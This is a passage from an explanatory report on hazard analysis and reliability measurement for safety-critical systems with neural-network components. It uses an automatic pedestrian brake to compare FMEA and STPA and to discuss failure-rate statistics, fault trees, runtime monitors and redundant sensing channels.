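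Medical records have similar gaps. Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so a company could correct a faulty model without appearing in their figures. Some errors may never reach a database. If a network misses a small tumour and the doctor agrees that the scan is normal, the patient goes home. If the tumour is found a year later, someone would have to re-examine the old scan to discover the network's error.

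## How can hazard analysis find these failures before an accident?

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system can reach a hazardous state. Engineers can start it on paper, before they train a network or road-test a vehicle, so it can reveal problems that would otherwise first appear in a recall. Two widely used methods search in opposite directions. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start from the parts of a system and work out what happens if each one fails. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they start from the losses people want to prevent and work out which of the system's actions could lead to them.

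### FMEA: from the parts upwards

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, at first for military hardware. The analyst divides the system into parts and writes down what each part has to do, how it could fail, and what could cause each failure. The analyst then traces the effects of each failure up, level by level, to the whole system, and notes how to detect the failure and what could prevent it or limit the harm.

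The table shows three rows of an FMEA for the camera-only pedestrian brake.

| Failure mode | Cause | Local effect | System effect | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera delivers a stale frame | The process that reads the camera hangs, and the software resends the last frame | The person's box stays the same size, so the tracker calculates a closing speed of zero | The car does not brake | Time of capture; comparison of consecutive frames | Reject old frames, restart the process, warn the driver |
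| The network misses a person in low-sun glare | The training images contain no glare | The network returns no box | The car does not brake | A monitor for unfamiliar inputs, which may miss it | Add glare to the training and test images; add radar |
| The software accepts an overexposed image | No rule limits brightness in each part of the frame | The network receives plain white where the person is | The car does not brake | Share of pixels at maximum brightness in each part of the frame | Reject the frame; warn the driver if rejections continue |

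All three failures have the same effect on the car but need different remedies. More training could help with glare, where the person is still visible, but not with the overexposed image. A team that listed both as "sun" in a single row might collect thousands of new images and still not fix the overexposure.

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) usually considers one cause at a time. Glare may do no harm if the driver is watching the road, and a glance at a phone may do no harm if the brake is working, but the FMEA table has no row for glare and a glance at a phone happening together.

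### The trouble with multiplying scores

Analysts often score each row to decide which failures to tackle first. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) used the car industry's scales, which rate severity, occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detection from 1 to 10. A detection score of 10 means that existing checks are least likely to catch the failure. Analysts multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number and start with the failures that have the highest numbers.

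The next table gives illustrative scores for the pedestrian brake, with a minor fault added for comparison.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person in glare | 10 | 5 | 8 | 400 |
| Overexposed image accepted | 10 | 5 | 4 | 200 |
| False "clean the camera" message | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 |
| Stale frame | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

The false message ranks above the stale frame, although one annoys the driver and the other can kill someone.

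A published analysis has the same problem. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) studied a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. They used scores from 1 to 5. Wrong signals from the vehicle's sensors, which could leave the driver without a warning, had a severity of 3 and a risk priority number of 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. A transmission that fails to shift down, which they linked to a potential crash, had a severity of 5 but a lower risk priority number of 5 × 2 × 4 = 40.

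Multiplying the scores treats them as amounts, but they are only ranks. On Sulaman and colleagues' occurrence scale, 1 stands for a probability of 0.01% and 5 for 50%. A failure scored 5 is therefore 5,000 times as likely as one scored 1, but if their other scores are equal, its product is only five times as high.

The direction of a scale can also reverse a ranking. Sulaman and colleagues describe a detection scale on which 5 means that checks are very likely to catch the cause, the opposite of the usual convention. Two of their brake failures had the same severity (4) and occurrence (3) but detection scores of 5 and 2, so multiplying the three scores gave 60 and 24. With the usual scale, the products would be 12 and 48.

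Occurrence is especially hard to score for a learned component. The 5 for glare is a guess, since the frequency of glare depends on where and when customers drive, and the next round of training could change how often the network fails in low sun. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, a 2025 review, machine learning can make scoring more consistent, but language models still give inconsistent scores that people have to check.

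A team can avoid the worst results by ranking failures by severity and using the other scores only to break ties. The FMEA handbook that the American and German car industries published in 2019 replaced the product of the scores with a lookup table that gives the most weight to severity.

### STPA: from the losses down

Leveson's *STPA Handbook* (2018) points out that components can interact unsafely even when each one works as designed. Leveson's method, STPA, therefore treats safety as a control problem, and analysts use it to look for ways a system could give the wrong command.

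The analysis begins with losses and hazards. For the pedestrian brake, the losses are death or injury to a pedestrian or to people in the car or nearby vehicles. The hazards are missed pedestrians and ghost braking, which Borg and colleagues identified for SMIRK.

Next, the analyst draws the system as a control loop. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its elements. A controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller decides what to do using a process model, its internal picture of the situation, which may be wrong. In the pedestrian brake, the loop works like this:

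1. The brake software is the controller. Its process model holds the distance *d* to a person and the closing speed *v*, or records that nobody is there.
2. If *d*/*v* falls below four seconds, the software sends the control action "brake".
3. The brakes slow the car, which is the controlled process.
4. The camera records the road ahead, and the wheel sensors measure the car's speed.
5. The network and the tracker turn these measurements into feedback, which updates the process model.

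The driver is another controller who can also brake. The driver's process model includes beliefs about the software, such as "the car will stop by itself". If the software loses track of a person and gives no warning, the driver has no feedback to correct that belief.

The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four types of unsafe control action, and the table applies them to "brake".

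| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The software does not command braking when a person is in the car's path and less than four seconds away | Missed pedestrian |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The software commands full braking when the road is clear and a lorry is close behind | Ghost braking |
| Too early, too late or out of order | At 70 km/h, the software commands braking only when the person is 15 metres away | Missed pedestrian |
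| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software releases the brakes while the person is still in the car's path | Missed pedestrian |

Every entry includes a context, because whether braking is safe depends on the situation. For example, braking that starts 15 metres from the person is the correct command but comes too late. Even at a deceleration of 9.7 metres per second squared, which is very hard braking on a dry road, the car would hit the person at about 34 km/h. *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to emergency braking in a driverless car and also lists braking with too little force.

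Some of the failures in the last section fit these types well. Uber's software held back braking for a second, which is a control action provided too late. Cruise's robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it, which is a control action provided when it causes a hazard. These matches are easy to make in hindsight, but an analyst in 2017 would have had to think of the right context beforehand.

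### Tracing an unsafe action to its cause

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the software does not command braking for a person ahead. One possible reason is that its process model has a closing speed of zero because the software is resending an old frame with a new timestamp. This is the stale frame from the FMEA table, found this time by working back from the unsafe action. It leads to requirements for the stuck-frame checks described earlier, such as having the camera stamp each frame at capture.

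The software can release the brakes early even when neither the data nor the network is at fault. Suppose the car is braking for a small child who, in the last few metres, drops below the camera's field of view. The network correctly detects nobody in the frame. After several frames without a detection, the tracker deletes the child's track, as its designers intended, and the software releases the brakes because its process model no longer contains anyone. The car rolls towards the child although every component has met its specification. Under Smith and colleagues' hazard contribution modes, the network's output counts as expected and accurate.

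An FMEA of the camera, network and tracker could easily overlook this case, because none of them fails. STPA leads to a requirement for the whole loop that an empty frame alone must not end braking once it has begun. The Waymo car that lost sight of a police officer directing traffic had a similar problem.

Working downwards also helps with learned components because a team can guard against a failure without knowing all its causes. The statement "the software does not command braking when a person is in the car's path" covers every reason for missing a person, including those nobody has thought of. A team could respond by adding radar that triggers braking for any solid object in the car's path, without first listing every pose, garment and kind of light that might confuse the network.

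Finding the detailed causes is harder. Sulaman and colleagues rated this step as hard because there can be so many causes. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for the step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to expose gaps in the list of causes. STPA also has no step for ranking what it finds. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to controllers that learn by trial and error, describes STPA as a worst-case method. A team can therefore end up with a long list and no guidance on where to start.

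The result of a hazard analysis also depends on the analysts' assumptions. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the braking system had predictions of other objects' paths. This is a reasonable way to limit the work, but it gives analysts little reason to ask what happens when the network misses a person and the braking system has no predicted path for them.

### Adapting the methods to learned components

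An FMEA needs parts with defined functions, but nobody can state the function of any one of a neural network's millions of parameters. *The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics, therefore treats the steps of development as the parts.

They divide development into eleven steps, from deciding which data to request to analysing how the deployed model performs. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of failures at each step, and a template pairs these failures with known remedies. Failures during data ingestion include dropped messages and badly synchronised sensors. Late data collection can leave a model trained on images from the wrong season. The pedestrian brake's glare failure might have started at the first step, if nobody requested images with low sun.

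Some of the template's remedies are a poor match for the failures they address. For incorrectly scaled data, it recommends automating feature design, which would not necessarily reveal that a distance was in feet. The template also keeps the risk priority number. Schmitt and colleagues do not intend the template as a stand-alone tool, and they leave a worked example of its benefits to a later paper.

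An analyst can also ask how the network's output could be wrong without examining its internal workings. The 2019 car-industry handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) adds "early" and separates outputs that are quantities from those that are categories.

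Their example is a cruise control that reads speed limit signs. The distance to a sign is a quantity, so it can be too large. The speed limit is one of a fixed set of categories, so a wrong limit is simply incorrect, which they class as a partial function. The two can fail independently, since the software may read a sign correctly but place it too far away. Likewise, the pedestrian brake can detect a person correctly but overestimate the distance by 20 metres.

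Campean and colleagues also distinguish a failure in one or a few instances from one that lasts for a whole sequence. The pedestrian brake would lose a tenth of a second in the first case and never brake in the second. But a list of wrong outputs does not show which inputs cause them. A person in a reflective cape and a person lying in the road could both result in the output "no person", so engineers still need to study conditions such as light, weather and clothing.

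Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extend FMEA in another direction, beyond the component. Their AI-FMEA covers four levels:

- **Technical components**, such as a model that gives a wrong prediction.
- **The operational loop**, such as a system that skips a check or asks a person for help too late.
- **The conduct of AI agents**, such as an action that nobody authorised.
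- **Networks and governance**, such as several agents repeating one another's mistake.

The framework lists typical causes, warning signs and controls for each failure mode. If the input data drift, for instance, the cause may be a new sensor, a warning sign may be more errors on a fixed set of test cases, and one control is to re-test the affected functions. Much of the framework concerns agents that use software tools, so a system that brakes for pedestrians would mainly need the first two levels.

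STPA needs less adaptation, because a controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied it to three AI systems, including one designed to predict sepsis in premature babies, and found that its main concepts needed few changes. Their guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), covers development as well as operation and links each harm to the people who could prevent it. For the pedestrian brake, the manufacturer's safety team would also be a controller. One of its control actions would be to require images with low sun, and the team could fail to do this or do it only after training had finished.

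*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes DeepSTPA, which examines the learned component's development process and inner functions in more detail than ordinary STPA. It found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer. The gain is to be expected, because considering more control actions usually reveals more ways for them to go wrong.

### Does FMEA suit AI at all?

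In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI. The method comes from hardware safety, where parts fail at random and at rates engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, so treating them as random does not reveal the design mistakes behind them. Learned models add a difficulty, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. Studying parts separately also misses behaviour that emerges only when they work together. Khlaaf still accepts FMEA for component-level defects, as part of a broader analysis of the whole system and its operational design domain.

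Pan and colleagues argue that FMEA and other reliability methods still work for AI if engineers first define what counts as a failure, the operating conditions and the evidence required. They count an unacceptable action as a failure even if the final answer is correct. They also treat evidence as out of date once the model, its data or the surrounding software changes significantly. They agree that analysing components separately is not enough. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed.

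Khlaaf's point about random failures is a strong objection to the occurrence score but a weaker one to the list of failure modes. Even without a failure rate, the glare row in the FMEA table is useful if it prompts someone to collect images with low sun. The point about interactions is harder to answer, because the child below the camera's view does not appear in any row. Pan and colleagues address interactions by adding levels for the operational loop, conduct and governance. At those levels, an analyst asks much the same questions as in STPA, so the two sides disagree more about whether to call the analysis FMEA than about what it should examine.

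### What the methods found on the same system

Sulaman and colleagues' comparison offers some evidence on this dispute. On the same collision avoidance system, FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. They counted 13 as common to both, which leaves 8 that only FMEA found and 9 that only STPA found. But two STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so 11 of the 22 STPA hazards had a match and 11 did not.

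FMEA found hazards that STPA missed, including a failed switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker posing as a measuring device. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Sharma and colleagues that the causes STPA identifies are a superset of those found by other techniques. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) reports that STPA is often seen this way.

The hazards that only STPA found include three forms of unwanted automatic braking. Ghost braking is one of the two hazards that SMIRK's pedestrian brake has to avoid, so an FMEA that missed it would cover only the other. However, FMEA found about as many software hazards as STPA, which is evidence that it works for more than hardware. Both results are weak evidence about neural networks in particular, because the analysis treated object detection as a simple block.

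The difference between the lists may also partly reflect who wrote them. A researcher with 20 years of experience carried out the FMEA, and another with 5 years carried out the STPA. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared groups of people using each method on software. Those using STPA were 12% more effective on average than those using FMEA, but they took 22 minutes longer. The two methods did not differ significantly in ease of use.

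Rismani, Shelby and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a pipeline that developers use to prepare training data for a text-to-image model, though this pipeline is not safety-critical. FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA 22 unsafe control actions. Both revealed filters that remove too much or too little, including a language filter that deletes new English words because it does not recognise them. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for safe data might send its requirements to the product team too late.

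These comparisons show that each method can find hazards the other misses, which is a good reason to use both. None of them checked the lists against later accidents, so they do not show which method prevents more harm. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) also discusses combining methods for automatic emergency brakes. For the pedestrian brake, a team could use STPA to find the dangerous commands and then FMEA to search the camera, data pipeline and network for causes.

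The extra work can be small at first. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues spent 10 to 12 hours analysing one stage with each method, so using both took about three working days. These analyses were partial, and a full one for a car would take much longer. Even a full analysis would not measure how often the network misses a person in glare.

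## Can the failure rate of a neural network be measured?

To measure how often a pedestrian brake fails, engineers have to run it and count the failures. The count gives a failure rate only if they also state what counts as a failure, how often each kind of situation occurs in use (the operating profile), and the number of demands, hours or miles over which they counted (the exposure). For the brake, a failure could be not braking in time for a person in the car's path. The exposure is then the number of times the car encounters a person in its path, and the profile includes the share of these encounters that happen at night or in low sun.

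A benchmark score provides none of this. A network that detects the person in 99% of test images might miss each pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred, which rarely matters. With the same score, it might instead detect 99 out of 100 pedestrians in every frame and never detect the other one, so the car doesn't brake for that person. The mix of test images may also differ from what customers encounter, as described earlier.

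It may seem odd to give a trained network a failure probability at all, since it always returns the same output for the same input. The chance comes from the inputs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a network *f* as

Σ 1_f(*x*) × *P*(*x*)

where *P*(*x*) is how often the input *x* occurs, 1_f(*x*) is 1 if the network's answer to *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the sum covers all possible inputs. If *P* changes, so does the failure probability, even though the network is the same.

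The right unit also depends on when the system acts. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that failures per hour suit a system that is always in control of something dangerous, while the probability of failure on demand suits one that acts only in an emergency, like the pedestrian brake.

### The rule of three

Suppose each demand on a system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a test of *n* demands produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

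(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Engineers need about 30,000 demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a brake fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 demands in total, and if two occur, about 63,000.

A small test is weak evidence of a low error rate, even when it finds no errors. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a runtime monitor that raised no false alarms in 100 observations of normal operation. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, by a calculation slightly stricter than the rule of three.

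Testing 30,000 demands is feasible. If each encounter with a pedestrian lasts ten seconds, a simulator running at normal speed takes 83 hours. The result applies to real roads only if the simulated images and the mix of situations are realistic enough.

### Billions of hours and miles

A common requirement for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

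Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the average wait for a single failure would be over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. To meet that limit, software that processes ten inputs a second can fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them. The expected wait falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives only one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second, but flight controls receive inputs far more often.

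Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. If an observer knows nothing in advance and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. Anyone who claims much higher reliability than that needs strong evidence from before the test.

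American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

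In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. The objection to the assumed fleet size is fair, and Waymo's fleet has driven 271 million driverless miles. But Jones's calculation requires cars that are already on the road, while Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could demonstrate before release. Strigini, whose defence of the argument Jones quotes, adds that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

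### Neighbouring frames are not separate tests

The rule of three requires independent demands, and camera frames are far from independent. At ten frames a second, a four-second approach to a pedestrian produces 40 nearly identical images, and a network that handles one correctly will probably handle the next correctly too. A test of 30,000 frames contains only 750 such approaches. If the network completes the test without a miss, the upper bound on its chance of missing a person for a whole approach is 3/750, or 1 in 250. Treating the frames as independent would wrongly put the miss rate per frame below 1 in 10,000.

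*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) shows how much this matters with the KITTI and nuScenes driving datasets. Patel and Jung used groups of networks to detect cars in lidar scans. They rejected any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, to keep the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit. They chose the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested it in another, such as rain.

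When Patel and Jung counted every frame as a separate test, some thresholds clearly broke their limits at long distances and in rain. When they instead counted whole recordings, because frames in the same recording are not independent, neither dataset had enough recordings to show that any target limit was met or broken. The AUROC of the uncertainty scores did not fall in rain, so checking it would not have revealed that the threshold had stopped working. Some thresholds stayed within the limit in a new condition but rejected most of the correct detections.

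Errors can also spread between components. Pan and colleagues describe a simulator study that put deliberate errors into a self-driving car's object detection and its estimate of its own position. The study modelled the error rate of each component *m* as

*λ*_m(*t*) = *λ*⁰_m(*t*) + the increases triggered by recent errors in other components

where *λ*⁰_m is the component's own error rate. This model fitted the results better than models that treated the components as independent. Multiplying separately measured error rates can therefore make it seem much less likely than it is that two components fail together.

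### New conditions and new versions

A failure rate applies only to the operating profile it was measured on. If 1% of the 30,000 failure-free demands involved low sun, only 300 demands tested that condition, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. A customer who often drives west in the evening can't rely on the overall bound of 1 in 10,000.

Software changes also make the failure rate hard to measure. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only if the cars drove them with the same software version, so each new version needs some road testing of its own. Retraining a neural network can change every parameter, and D'Amour and colleagues' experiments showed that even random choices in training can change individual answers. A network retrained to cope better with glare could therefore fail to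 detect someone it used to detect.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes giving earlier evidence some weight after a change of context, because discarding it would waste useful information. In the paper's example, a car that has driven in winter will now drive in summer, and the claim is that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The example assumes 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confidence that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with these assumptions.

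After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. The older winter evidence therefore helps, but each scenario counts for much less than a summer one. How much less depends on the 90%, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base on an assumed fall in the share of difficult scenarios from 14% to 9%. They leave software updates to later work, and a similar figure would be much harder to justify for a retrained network.

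### From a system target to a network requirement

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down into its causes. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and the event's probability is roughly the sum of the causes' probabilities if those are small. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, and the event's probability is the product of the causes' probabilities if the causes are independent.

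Suppose the pedestrian brake fails if the network misses the person (1 in 1,000 demands), the camera breaks (1 in 100,000) or the brakes fail (1 in 100,000). Combining these with an OR gate gives a failure probability of about 0.00102 per demand. If the driver also fails to brake in one of ten such cases, an AND gate gives 0.000102. This product assumes that the driver and the system fail independently, so it is too low if low sun can dazzle the driver and the camera at the same time.

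Pai used a fault tree to work in the other direction, from a target for an aircraft to a requirement for its neural network. The network is part of a design for an emergency braking system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. Pai considers only the system's alert to the pilots and not its automatic braking. The derivation runs as follows:

1. The unwanted event is a malfunction of the alert. Its limit is 1 in 1,000 flight hours, because the pilots should see the sign themselves.
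2. The alert malfunctions if the warning display or the braking controller does. The controller can malfunction because the sign detector does.
3. An earlier analysis gave missed signs a budget of 4 in 10,000 flights and halved it, assuming two signs per flight. The detector may therefore miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.
4. The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least 6. It fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more.
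5. If each image has a miss probability *p*, independent of the others, the chance of failure is the sum from *i* = 7 to 12 of C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ. Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12.
6. This equals 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000.

A network that misses one image in ten thus seems good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. Pai also calculates that estimating the network's error rate to within 0.012 takes 26,393 independent samples, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the estimate is off by more than that.

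Step 5 is the weak point because neighbouring images are correlated. Suppose the network finds the sign in all 12 images on nine out of ten approaches, and in none on the tenth. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges the correlation and argues that the formula is suitable for setting requirements but not for checking whether a finished component meets them. Engineers need real image sequences for that check. By the rule of three, testing the target directly takes 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign.

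*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that splitting a rare event into more frequent ones can also reduce testing. Suppose the pedestrian brake's network produces a false box once in 10 hours, and one false box in 1,000 causes ghost braking. Ghost braking then happens once in 10,000 hours. Engineers can measure the first rate on the road in a few hundred hours and the second in a simulator by inserting false boxes. This works only if the inserted boxes resemble the ones the network produces.

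### Updating the risk while the car drives

Fault trees usually describe average risk over a long period. A Bayesian network can update the risk estimate during operation. It is a diagram of linked variables, not a neural network, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Suppose a sign classifier is wrong 2% of the time, and a monitor flags 90% of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones. When the monitor flags an answer, the chance that the answer is wrong rises from 2% to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.049), or 27%.

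*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) builds a larger version for a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a lead vehicle. A neural network trained on German traffic signs reads the speed limit. SafeML, the drift test described earlier, compares each image with training images of the predicted sign and flags it as reliable or unreliable. The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle in front and the quality of its sensors. It gives probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", which calls for a simpler driving mode.

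Without SafeML, a misread sign could make a dangerous situation look normal. In one case, a vehicle was travelling at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, but the most probable state was still "fully safe", at 42%, while "critical ML failure" was at 4%. With SafeML's flag raised, "critical ML failure" became the most probable state in all eight cases tested, with a probability of either 54.08% or 42.49%.

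In two of those eight cases, the neural network had read the sign correctly and the flag was a false alarm. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider this acceptable because the vehicle only switches to a more cautious mode. But they report just ten cases with SafeML, which is too few to estimate how often it would raise false alarms or miss errors. The 54.08% comes from the probability tables in the Bayesian network, which is why it is identical in six cases with different signs. It is not a measured failure rate. The method is a reasonable way to combine warnings, but someone still has to check those tables against real failures.

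### Does a system get more reliable with each fix?

Reliability growth models estimate how a failure rate falls as developers find and fix faults. Pan and colleagues count retraining as a kind of repair and apply the idea to self-driving cars tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The events are disengagements, when a car leaves automated mode, often because a safety driver takes over. They modelled the expected number of events in month *t* as

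miles driven × e^(*α* + *βt*)

so a negative *β* means fewer events per mile over time.

If disengagements occurred independently at the modelled rate, the variance of the monthly counts would about equal their mean. Waymo's variance was twice the mean and Pony AI's was three times the mean, so disengagements clustered in some months. Pan and colleagues widened the margins of error to allow for this, and the intervals in the table are based on the wider margins.

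| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI improved, while Waymo's decline could be chance. Waymo had the lowest rate of the four, so Cruise's improvement doesn't make it safer than Waymo. Disengagement counts are also a poor substitute for crash counts. They leave out dangerous behaviour that the safety driver doesn't notice, and a change of routes could lower the rate without any change in the software.

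Reliability growth slows down even when it is real. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a military-style command and control program, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. A fix can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applied growth models to 51 months of Waymo disengagements and recommended them for a more modest purpose, planning tests.

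### Should a number decide whether a system is approved?

Littlewood and Strigini argue that if the rest of a safety analysis uses numerical risks, it is unreasonable to exempt the software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) adds that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk that a measurement would reveal, although measurement won't be practical in every case. For neural networks, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a two-stage approval. The first stage sets a maximum failure rate and a range of changes to the input, and the second tests the network on random samples from that range. The test needs no access to the network's parameters, and anyone can repeat it. But, like the proofs described earlier, the resulting certificate covers only the stated range.

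The opposing view is that such numbers look more certain than they are. Civil aviation has deliberately avoided failure probabilities for software and instead requires more rigorous development where failures would be more serious. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as how quickly testers find defects, because the available methods did not deserve confidence. The paper also notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that extremely low failure rates are hard to demonstrate this way.

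The objection is decisive against a claim of one failure in a billion hours, but much weaker against a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. Developers can also increase exposure in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that starts with limited use and predicts safe operation only for a short period ahead. The predictions improve as failure-free experience accumulates, and the developer can then expand the service, though early passengers and pedestrians still bear a risk that nobody has measured well.

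Tests are also much better at ruling out a system than at approving it. If a brake's true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 demands, the chance of three or more failures in the first 1,000 would be about 1 in 6,500, so three missed people would be enough to reject that rate. A thousand demands without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 330.

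## How can a system stay safe when its AI component fails?

Training, checking and testing can't bring a network's failure rate to zero, so engineers also design the rest of the system to cope when the network is wrong. They can add a second detector, let a simpler program overrule the network, slow a car down when its information is poor, or hand control to a person. All of these designs have weaknesses, and a common one is that the backup fails for the same reason as the network.

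### Why two channels miss the same person

A channel is a complete path from a sensor to a decision. Suppose the pedestrian brake has a camera channel and a radar channel, and the car brakes if either detects someone. If each channel misses 1 person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose 10% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray. These shared misses, which engineers call common-cause failures, occur once in 10,000 encounters (0.1 × 0.001). The other misses coincide in fewer than one encounter in a million (0.0009 × 0.0009). The brake therefore fails about 100 times as often as it would if all misses were independent.

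Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula for two channels with the same small miss rate *p*:

joint miss rate ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the channels' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. For pairs of small networks that classify handwritten letters or tiny photographs, the researchers measured a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74 when the networks had the same training data and 0.57 to 0.66 when they had separate data. Changing the design or the starting parameters made almost no difference. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) likewise found that different training data reduced shared errors more than a different design did. Networks that received different views of a three-dimensional digit had a correlation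 of only about 0.25.

The table applies the formula to two channels that each miss 1 person in 1,000.

| Correlation | Example | Both channels miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent channels | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | Very weak correlation | 1 in 91,000 |
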